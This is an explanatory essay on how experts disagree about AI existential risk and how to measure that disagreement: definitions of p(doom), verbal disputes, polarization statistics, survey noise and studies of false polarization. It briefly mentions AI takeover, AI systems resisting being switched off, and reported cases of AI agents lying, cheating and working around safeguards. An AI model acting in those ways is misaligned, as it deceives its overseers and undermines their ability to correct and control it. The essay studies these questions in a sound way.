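# How much experts disagree about AI risk, and how to measure it

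## What it means for experts to disagree about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, forecasters and public policy scholars disagree about whether future AI systems could kill all humans or irreversibly take control of human affairs. Many have estimated the probability, and their estimates differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance at effectively zero.

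People who disagree about AI's future can still agree on what to do about it. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, perhaps reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read opposing account by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier inventions brought. Yet in November 2025 the two teams published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. The essay supports openness from AI developers, independent audits, and governments able to track what the technology can do. It opposes autonomous AI control of critical systems and any unmonitored process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

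Either that overlap is smaller than it looks, or the numbers are a poor measure of what these people disagree about. We need some definitions to tell which.

### One number, many questions

The term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It began on internet forums around 2009 and reached newspapers and podcasts in 2023. People often give the figure without a date or a definition of doom. Isaac King objects to this in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), which lists some of the things a speaker may mean. These include the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), we die soon after. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. A person who thinks today's language models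 will never lead to AGI could put the first chance at "almost nil" and the third at "very likely" without contradiction.

Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Tom, agree about the risks from AI. Both think there is a 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, a 2% chance that it does so later, and a 24% chance that humanity survives but at some date permanently loses control to AI systems. Nadia defines doom as extinction by 2100, so her p(doom) is 4%. Tom defines it as extinction or permanent loss of control at any date, so he adds the three figures and gets 30%. A journalist who prints both numbers will appear to report a large disagreement about risk, although Nadia and Tom differ only in how they define doom.

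Something similar can happen with a single person. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that Paul Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, saw about a 50% chance of doom. In the same spring of 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The last figure included a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments that no AI system had forced on anyone. The 50% is probably closest to this broadest event, but a reader of the headline could easily have taken it to mean extinction. Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. This is response noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question without a change of belief.

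The event needs a definition as well as a date. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from a catastrophic event, which might strike a tenth of the world's population but from which civilisation could recover. They also sort the risks by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen; AI systems may pursue goals that their makers never intended (misalignment); or the spread of AI through economies and governments may gradually weaken human control without anyone intending it (systemic risk). Two people who both define doom as extinction are still estimating different things if one worries mainly about engineered plagues and the other counts only AI systems with goals of their own.

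P(doom) also depends on what humanity does in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, dislikes the measure too. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he asks for probabilities that depend on the action taken, and suggests that people exchange answers to the question of what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. One commenter points out that this question has its own ambiguities, beginning with whose policy it is.

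*In partial defence of p(doom)* (2026) defends the figure as a quick way to notice that a disagreement exists, after which the useful conversation is about reasons. An answer below 1% and an answer of 80% call for different conversations. That seems right for very large gaps. Differences of definition can account for the gap between 4% and 30%, but they probably couldn't account for the gap between LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. For smaller gaps, the speaker has to name the event and the date so that a sceptic knows what claim to dispute. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger did this in September 2026 with an estimate for the next decade, which McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

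### What the disagreement can be about

Some disagreements are about facts and forecasts, such as what current systems can do or when AI will automate AI research. Others are about causal models, meaning beliefs about what would lead to what. For example, two people may both expect superintelligence by 2035 but disagree about whether its makers could switch it off.

Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about whether curing diseases and ending poverty would justify the risk. Their disagreement is about values, so no experiment on an AI system would settle it.

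Disagreements about policy draw on all of these and raise further questions. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Someone could share the group's forecasts and values and still reject the delay because they think some country would cheat. People can also want the same audit while rejecting each other's reasons for it. This is partly why it is attractive to argue about concrete proposals. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to bring that approach to what they regard as a polarized debate over AGI strategy.

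Some disagreements are about words. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the standard recent account of these, and it starts from a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them, and a group of people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means passing from north of the squirrel to east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they separate the two senses they have nothing left to argue about.

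Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. This includes cases where people use one word for two things, and cases where both people defer to a word's ordinary meaning but one of them is wrong about what it is.

Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that doesn't require people to say what they mean by a term, which they are often bad at. The parties stop using the term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would resolve at least part of the original dispute. The dispute is substantive if they find one and probably verbal if they don't. If a replacement word seems just as unclear, they stop using that too and repeat the test. In a variant, the "subscript gambit", the word is split into numbered copies, one for each side's definition.

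Nadia and Tom now distinguish doom₁, extinction by 2100, from doom₂, permanent loss of control at any date. Both put doom₁ at 4% and doom₂ at 30%, so their dispute was wholly verbal. A third researcher, Ruth, gives a p(doom) of 1%, by which she means extinction by 2100. Her public figure is 29 points below Tom's, but their real disagreement about doom₁ is only 3 points. Ruth hasn't given an estimate for doom₂, so the gap between them there is unknown. Chalmers would call Ruth and Tom's dispute partly verbal, and most public disputes over p(doom) are probably partly verbal too.

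The test has limits. Its result applies only to a particular pair of people, because whether their dispute is verbal depends on what else they agree on. So the test can't show that the whole argument over AI risk is verbal. Chalmers also allows that a real disagreement can remain when people no longer have the words to state it. If a language's only moral word were "good", for example, two people barred from using it could still disagree about morality but couldn't express the disagreement. Arguments about whether a risk is acceptable may sometimes come close to this. Definitions can also have practical consequences, since a law banning "superintelligence" would depend on the word's definition to determine who had broken it.

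People may also be too quick to call a dispute merely verbal, because doing so seems to settle it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, describes the usual view that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, the charge carries a heavy burden of proof when made against philosophers, who choose their words with care. The suspicion is easier to justify when someone offers a percentage off the cuff in a podcast, but it still has to be tested.

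### Who counts as an expert

No profession specializes in AI catastrophe the way cardiologists specialize in the heart. Researchers who publish at machine learning conferences know how the systems work and where they fail. But assessing the risk also requires predicting how companies, armies and governments will use systems that nobody has built yet.

Safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments for catastrophe. But people who find those arguments weak seldom make a career of studying them, so safety researchers are partly self-selected for finding them convincing. Field found that each of these two groups also tends to know the other's concepts less well than its own.

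Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Their record is evidence of good judgment, but mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Policy scholars know how states regulate dangerous technologies and how slowly organisations take up new tools, but they mostly depend on others to tell them what the tools will be able to do.

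A poll's result therefore depends partly on whom it asks. Polls of safety researchers and conference authors could differ widely even if each accurately measured the views of its own group. The best-known probability estimates come from another group, company founders and prize-winners whom journalists ask because they are famous. Within any of these populations, "the concerned group" and "the sceptical group" are neutral names for those who give high and low probabilities of AI catastrophe.

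### How large a disagreement is, and how large it looks

Actual disagreement is the difference between people's beliefs, measured from their own answers. Perceived disagreement is the difference that people think exists between themselves and others, or between two groups. It depends on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. For example, if the typical answer is 30% in the concerned group and 5% in the sceptical group, but the sceptics guess that the concerned group would say 80%, the actual gap is 25 points and the gap the sceptics perceive is 75. False polarization is the amount by which perceived disagreement exceeds actual disagreement, which is 50 points in this example.

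Experts are polarized, in the strict sense, when their answers gather into separate clusters. If ten experts give answers spaced evenly from 5% to 95%, and in another group of ten, five say 25% and five say 75%, both groups average 50%, and in both the answers lie an average of 25 points from that figure. The first group has a wide spread, which is the distance between individual answers, but only the second is polarized. Reporting that experts "range from 5% to 95%" doesn't show whether their answers form clusters, and neither does a televised debate between one person from each end.

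Such a debate can exaggerate the disagreement by leaving out everyone in the middle or by setting Nadia's 4% against Tom's 30%. It can also understate the disagreement. Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal, and Yudkowsky complains that people with the same p(doom) may hold wildly different models of how things work. One person may say 10% because she expects governments to halt the most dangerous work in time, and another because he expects the systems to be easy to control. Their disagreement will become visible when a government proposes the halt.

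People can also misidentify what they disagree about and argue hard over something on which they roughly agree. In a hypothetical example from a comment on King's post, Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI systems but not their lives. Bob takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone, so he answers 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. He doesn't tell Alice that he also thinks the loss of power is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice leaves believing that Bob is optimistic about what will happen. Their forecasts are nearly the same, but they disagree about whether the outcome would be acceptable, which neither has mentioned.

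A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main issue, and a double crux is a crux for both sides. For example, if a sceptic would be alarmed to learn that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, and a worried person would be reassured to learn that they won't, then whether the systems will resist is a double crux for those two people.

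## Putting disagreement into numbers

Even if everyone in a survey means the same thing by "doom", their answers can look close together or far apart depending on how researchers summarize them. Each of the usual measures leaves out some information about the answers.

| Measure | What it is | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest answer minus lowest | Everyone in between; it also tends to grow as more people answer |
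| Interquartile range | Width of the middle half of the answers | The top and bottom quarters, however extreme |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | Whether many people disagree or a few hold extreme views |
| Gap between group medians | Middle answer in one group minus middle answer in the other | Disagreement inside each group |
| Share of variance explained by group | Variance of the group means, weighted by group size, divided by the variance of all answers | The size of the gap, which can be tiny if members of each group agree closely |
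| Overlap | Area that two groups' distributions have in common | How far apart the groups are once they no longer overlap |
| Test for two peaks | Comparison of the answers with a single-peaked distribution | Real groups that are fairly close together |

### Spread and camps

In the earlier example, the ten experts with evenly spaced estimates have a range of 90 points and a standard deviation of 29, while the ten split between 25% and 75% have a range of 50 points and a standard deviation of 25. By both measures, the group without camps disagrees more. The interquartile range is 50 points in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the camps either.

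To measure the distance between camps, researchers first have to decide who belongs to which. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish groups based on the answers themselves, such as the people around each peak, from groups defined independently of them, for instance by level of education. This choice can greatly change the measured distance. Suppose the ten evenly spaced answers come from five forecasters, who say 5%, 25%, 45%, 65% and 85%, and five safety researchers, who say 15%, 35%, 55%, 75% and 95%. The medians are 10 points apart, and profession explains only 3% of the variance. If the same people are instead split into the five lowest answers and the five highest, the gap between the medians grows to 50 points and group membership explains 76% of the variance, even though the answers are the same and still form no clusters.

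*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the concerned group's estimate of the risk was 25% and the sceptical group's was 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. This is the gap between two groups that already differed in how worried they were, and it doesn't show how many experts hold views in between.

A small gap between groups can be misleading too. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales of political opinion, where one unit is the standard deviation of the world's respondents. Israelis and South Koreans have almost the same average position on social questions, but opinions vary much more within Israel (standard deviation 0.78) than within South Korea (0.30). In the typical country, people over 65 are 0.29 units more conservative on these questions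 than people under 30. Since the standard deviation within a country is roughly 0.8 units, the two age groups' distributions overlap by about six sevenths.

Testing for two peaks is the most direct way to look for camps. The standard method, Hartigan's dip test, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the answers and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. A large gap suggests more than one peak. But two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one peak when their centres are two standard deviations apart or less. At exactly two standard deviations, the curves overlap by only about a third, so the test can miss two camps whose answers mostly differ from each other's.

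*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) uses an alternative called Sarle's bimodality coefficient. In its simplest form, it is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and higher values are supposed to indicate two peaks. It's a risky choice for p(doom), because lopsided answers can raise it even without a second peak. An exponential distribution, which has one peak at zero and a long tail, scores 0.56, the same as a flat distribution.

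Measures of spread and tests for two peaks can rank the same populations very differently. When Ibrahim and colleagues ranked 131 countries by standard deviation and then by the dip statistic, the rankings had a correlation of −0.15. Bramson and colleagues describe nine properties that people call polarization, including how closely each group's members agree and how equal the groups are in size, and any of these can rise while another stays the same or falls. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, notes that there is no agreed way to rank cases between full consensus and an even split at the extremes. Most surveys of experts probably fall between those two cases.

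According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field found one camp that views AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), and another that views it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. The distribution of experts' p(doom) estimates could still have a single peak even if they were that sharply divided over what AI is.

### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by 19.9 percentage points, or by a factor of 200. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), 20% is −1.39 and 0.1% is −6.91, a difference of about 5.5.

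Whether to measure disagreement in percentage points or ratios depends on the decision. Percentage points suit a choice that weighs the whole risk against a fixed benefit. Someone who would accept a 5% chance of extinction for the benefits AI might bring would go ahead whether the estimate was 0.1% or one in a million, so the difference of less than 0.1 percentage points is negligible for this choice. Ratios suit decisions about how much to spend on reducing a risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk would be expected to save a thousand times as many lives if the risk is 0.1% as if it is one in a million.

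Log-odds are useful for questions about evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing some evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. To get from 0.1% to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Moving from 50% to 69.9% is also a change of 19.9 points, but it requires evidence only 2.3 times as likely.

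Log-odds also give the same distance whether a survey asks about extinction or survival. Stated as chances of survival, the two experts' answers are 80% and 99.9%. The ratio shrinks to 1.25, but the distance in log-odds is still 5.5. However, an answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so researchers have to drop such answers or replace them with a small number, and the standard deviation can depend heavily on the number they pick.

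Whether experts look polarized can depend on the scale. If their answers in log-odds follow a bell curve centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of 2.0, the distribution has one peak. Plotted as percentages, the same answers have two peaks, near 2% and 98%, because the percentage scale squeezes large differences in log-odds into a small space at each end.

False polarization, the perceived gap minus the actual gap, also depends on the scale. Suppose the median sceptic says 0.1% and the median concerned expert says 20%, while an onlooker guesses that they say 1% and 40%. The perceived gap is 39 points and the actual gap is 19.9, so false polarization is about 19 points. In log-odds, however, the perceived gap is 4.2 and the actual gap is 5.5, so the onlooker has underestimated the disagreement. Researchers studying misperception should therefore choose their scale before they see the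 answers.

### Noise in the answers

Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, a swing of about 0.7 in log-odds either way. If all of a survey's participants had exactly his beliefs, and their answers varied from day to day as his do, the survey would still record different answers.

Researchers can estimate how much of the spread is noise by asking the same people two versions of a question. Suppose each answer is a stable belief plus a random error. If the errors on the two versions are unrelated, only the stable beliefs make people who answer high on one version tend to answer high on the other. The correlation between the versions, r, then equals the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people:

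stable variance ≈ r × observed variance

Suppose the observed standard deviation is 2.0 in log-odds and r is 0.6. The observed variance is 4.0 and the stable variance is about 2.4, so the corrected standard deviation is about 1.55. Someone one standard deviation above the mean then gives odds 4.7 times as high as someone at the mean, compared with 7.4 times before the correction.

The correction assumes that both versions measure the same belief and have errors of about the same size. It also assumes that a person's error on one version is unrelated to the error on the other and to the belief itself. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, r comes out too high and the correction removes too little noise. If the two versions cover different events, or people learn something important between answering them, r comes out too low and the correction removes real disagreement.

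A suitable pair of questions can be hard to find in an existing survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large survey of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each participant saw at most one of three wordings of a question about extinction. In a separate question, participants were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If a participant's answers to the two questions differed, the cause could be noise or doubt that such machines will ever exist.

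Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that measurement error accounts for 35% to 40% of the raw variance within countries in political surveys. They also found that different survey programmes placed the same population in different positions. Ignoring this made Iceland's public look like the most divided in the world, because its national election study placed Icelanders 0.78 units away from where the European Social Survey did. Correcting both problems cut the average country's standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.52. Pooling surveys of AI experts that word their questions differently risks a similar mistake, because differences in wording will look like disagreement among the experts.

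Noise exaggerates the overall spread of opinion, but it can also hide differences between groups. Random errors widen each group's distribution but leave its average roughly unchanged, so the groups overlap more and group membership explains less of the variance. On attitudes to democracy, differences between countries accounted for 18% of the variance before the two corrections and 42% afterwards.

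### Lopsided answers and round numbers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 participants estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. The standard deviation was 23 points, so an answer one standard deviation below the mean would be about −7%, which is impossible. The answers don't follow a bell curve, at least when measured in percentage points, and the standard deviation gives a poor idea of what a typical participant thinks.

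The mean is higher because an answer can be at most five points below 5% but up to 95 points above it. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. Their mean is 19% and their median is 5%. Without the 80% answer, the mean drops to 4% and the median only to 3%. Forecasts of dates can have the same problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older expert survey, asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because answers could be at most 28 years earlier than the median but nearly 3,000 years later.

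The median describes the typical respondent. The mean makes more sense as an estimate of the risk if a policymaker thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, but it is sensitive to noise. If a person's stable belief is 1% and their answers are equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of ten in the odds, they will answer about 9% half the time and 0.1% the other half, which averages 4.6%. So noise can raise a survey's mean even when the errors are balanced in log-odds.

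Answers that cluster at 1%, 5% and 10% suggest rounding. People who believe 3%, 4% and 6% may all write 5%, and there is no obvious reason for beliefs about AI to cluster at round numbers. But there are other possible causes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal suggests that a well-known thinker might say 5% and others might then copy the figure or treat it as the moderate position. People may also say 5% to sound humble about something they know little about. In one of titotal's examples, a man gives 5% as the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

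These heaps can mislead in several ways. Changing a cut-off from "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" may remove a large block of people. A dip test may treat the heaps as separate peaks even though they aren't separate camps. And if someone believes the risk is one in a million but writes 1%, their answer is off by 9.2 in log-odds, far more than the gap between the concerned expert and the sceptic above. One public survey that titotal discusses suggests that answers can depend heavily on format. The median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of rare events and filled in "1 in X".

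### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A change of format can move the median by a factor of 600,000, so the answers may be too unreliable to justify this much arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, which the sceptic has to take on trust.

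Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which might otherwise earn that trust, can't demonstrate skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The second therefore overestimates every event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Yet under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better score. Under the Brier score, another common rule, each would have to make around a trillion.

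Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out. A rough calculation with the logarithmic rule suggests that detecting the difference would then take about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. So it's an exaggeration to call the error undetectable. But the objection seems right that a thousand forecasts of rare floods and bank failures wouldn't show that somebody can judge the risk from AI.

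People can also interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They also point out that 1% and 0.01% may both sound small, but with billions of lives at stake, 1% could appear to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

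Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting below the essay asks how they can be confident of this when the uncertainty runs in both directions, and whether policies should also work if the risk is high. The challenge seems fair, because a government that decides not to restrict AI has also made a judgment about the risk, whether or not it writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is defensible but rests partly on values.

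Their objection is less serious for the study of disagreement. They say that the estimates mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". Such estimates would be a poor guide to the danger, but they could still show that some people fret much more than others, provided each person's answers are reasonably stable, which researchers can check by asking the same people twice.

Even a stable number may not show why two people differ. Lohn proposes splitting each opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. A sceptic with 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 gets a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gets 25%. Both are equally certain that a catastrophe will happen, but their probabilities differ 250-fold because the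 sceptic sees much stronger evidence against it. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He concedes that their answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

Asking for probabilities under stated conditions also helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Two people could accept both figures and still give different overall estimates because they expect different rates of progress. Events in the next few years could help settle that disagreement.

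Although Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI, she has some sympathy for the objection. In *Science and speculation* (May 2026), she compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Strict standards of evidence make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that even a rough consensus took about eighty years to form. But strict standards also let people with very different starting beliefs agree on some facts. She fears that if governments relaxed them, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

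Cotra calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative, meaning that scientists haven't established them, just as they hadn't established Arrhenius's claim in 1896. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is and how much harm waiting could do. She argues that because AI changes so fast, relying on ordinary standards of evidence has "a serious chance of getting us killed". In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year made software developers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues there later studied tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

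Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. Researchers now have much more to study than they did a decade ago, including thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. This evidence doesn't justify any particular p(doom), and she doesn't claim that it does. She could agree completely with Narayanan and Kapoor about how weak the present evidence is and still disagree with them about whether it's safe to wait for more.

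## Experiments on opponents who overestimate their differences

Most of the evidence on false polarization comes from American students and voters arguing about abortion, guns and presidential candidates. Psychologists ask members of two opposing groups to state their own views and guess each group's views. The guessed gap between the groups is usually larger than the real one, although part of the excess depends on how the psychologists ask.

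### What liberals and conservatives made of one death

In 1986, a car struck and killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled from a group of white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, used the case to test how well liberals and conservatives understood each other. They gave 59 Stanford students a one-page summary and asked how strongly they believed statements about the events. Some statements reflected badly on the pursuers, for example that they had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic, and others on Griffith, for example that he had taken cocaine that night. The students also predicted how the study's 23 liberals and 20 conservatives would answer on average.

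The psychologists combined the answers into a score from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to his pursuers). Liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points, but both groups guessed about 36. The other students expected the average conservative to give answers more favourable to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually gave.

Dislike of the other side can't fully explain the overestimate. The study also included 16 students from the political middle, who guessed a gap of 41 points. Conservatives misjudged their own side more than the other, guessing 17 points too low for fellow conservatives and 10 points too high for liberals. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the error comes from how everyone sees partisans, not from a bias specific to partisans.

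They explain it by naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are and that any reasonable person would see them the same way. People who believe this need a reason why others disagree, and ideology is an easy one. When the students rated how much ideology had influenced judgments of the case, conservatives gave an average of 3.7 for themselves, 5.4 for other conservatives and 5.7 for liberals. Someone who thinks ideology determines other people's answers will expect those answers to match their side's position on every point.

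But people don't always overestimate their differences. In a companion study on abortion, 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life students said whether tighter laws would have certain consequences. On three harmful consequences, such as deaths from illegal abortions, the real gap between the groups averaged 19 percentage points, while pro-choice students guessed 45 and pro-life students 30. On two benign ones, such as the adoption of most unwanted babies, the real gap was 37 points, and both groups underestimated it, with pro-choice students guessing 32 and pro-life students 26.

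The samples were small and came from one university. Robinson and colleagues also worried that some students had described the most typical-seeming conservative when the instructions asked for the average one. That worry later became the main objection to this kind of research.

### Four decades of election surveys

*Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) looked for the same error in the American National Election Study, which surveys representative samples of Americans. Between 1970 and 2008, respondents placed themselves and the two main parties on seven-point scales covering ten issues, including government services, defence spending and the role of women. The gap they perceived between the parties was typically about twice the gap between the positions that self-described Democrats and Republicans gave for themselves. Both gaps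 nearly doubled over the period, so Americans kept overestimating their differences as those differences grew.

A survey described in the magazine *Behavioral Scientist* found a similar ratio of perceived to actual disagreement. On a scale from 0 (borders completely closed) to 100 (completely open), Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, and each party thought the gap was about twice its actual size.

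In the election surveys, the people who saw the widest gap identified strongly with a party and held extreme views that matched it. Independents saw a narrower gap than partisans, unlike the students from the middle in the Howard Beach study. The election surveys are probably the better guide on this point, with thousands of respondents against 16. People who saw a wide gap were also more likely to vote, donate and try to persuade others, whatever their own views. The surveys can't show whether seeing a wide gap made people more active or being active affected how wide a gap they saw.

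A weakness of this comparison is that respondents placed "the Democratic party" and "the Republican party", while Westfall and colleagues measured the actual gap between ordinary supporters. Washington Monthly's *The Exaggeration of Political Polarization in America* (2013) gives a hypothetical example in which the parties' officeholders stand at −2 and +2 on some scale and their average voters at −0.5 and +0.5. Someone who places the parties at −2 and +2 is right about the politicians, but a researcher who compares those answers with the voters' views would record a fourfold exaggeration. Some respondents in the election surveys may also have been thinking of politicians rather than voters.

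### What people think the other side thinks of them

Partisans also misjudge how their opponents see them. Psychologists use the term meta-perceptions for these second-order beliefs about oneself or one's own group. *False polarization* (Fernbach and Van Boven, 2021), a review of the research, reports that people consistently overestimate how negatively the other side feels about them, and that people with more extreme views overestimate more. Those with the most negative meta-perceptions also want more distance from their opponents and are more willing to support breaking democratic norms to benefit their party.

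*An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (Novak, Ramsey et al., 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,200 American partisans by Beyond Conflict, the nonprofit that published the report. Participants gave their views on immigration on a 100-point scale and then predicted how the other party would rate those views. The predictions were far off, and a film crew recorded people's surprise when they found out. Novak and colleagues think such errors worsen conflict. If Republicans believe that Democrats see them as less than human, they are likely to respond with contempt, which would make the belief more accurate.

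People can misjudge their allies in the same way. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance*, a report of four online studies with 7,082 participants, found that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how extreme their fellow partisans were. The largest errors were about intolerance, such as opposition to friendships across party lines. Participants who thought their own side was extreme were more nervous about giving their opinions and gave them less often. If moderates keep quiet for this reason, their party will sound more extreme than it is, and other members will misjudge it too.

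### Why the gap looks bigger

Fernbach and Van Boven attribute false polarization to categorical thinking, oversimplification and anger. Sorting people into categories makes members of different categories seem further apart and members of the same category seem more alike. For example, American states look more polarized on a map that colours them red or blue than on one in shades of purple. People asked about the "typical" Republican also tend to picture an especially clear example, who is more extreme than the average Republican.

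Opponents oversimplify both the reasons for each other's views and the policies they are arguing about. A man may support a tax cut without much thought, mainly because his party's leaders do. An opponent is likely to see his support as proof of different values, and so overestimate how far apart they are. People also overlook the details of policies when they stop arguing about costs and benefits and start arguing about sacred principles. Two people who want tax rates of 20% and 25% are close together, but they can seem far apart once they argue about whether taxation is theft.

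Anger can increase both actual and perceived disagreement. In one experiment, researchers made Democrats and Republicans angry about Hurricane Katrina and a mass shooting. The two groups' views on how to respond moved apart, and participants perceived an even larger gap between other Democrats and Republicans. Both effects were weaker among participants whom the researchers made sad about the same events.

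Steiglechner, Smaldino and Merico (2025), in *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization*, propose an explanation that requires neither anger nor hostility. They suggest that people judge how far away an opinion is by the variety of opinion in their own circle. For a single question, their model is:

perceived distance = difference between two opinions ÷ standard deviation within one's own group

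If someone's answer lies 20 points from yours and the standard deviation in your circle is 20 points, the perceived distance is 1. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the distance is 4, and the same person seems like an outlier. The model also implies that the more uniform of two groups will see a larger gap between them, and that if a group becomes more uniform, outsiders will seem to move away from it even if the outsiders haven't changed their minds.

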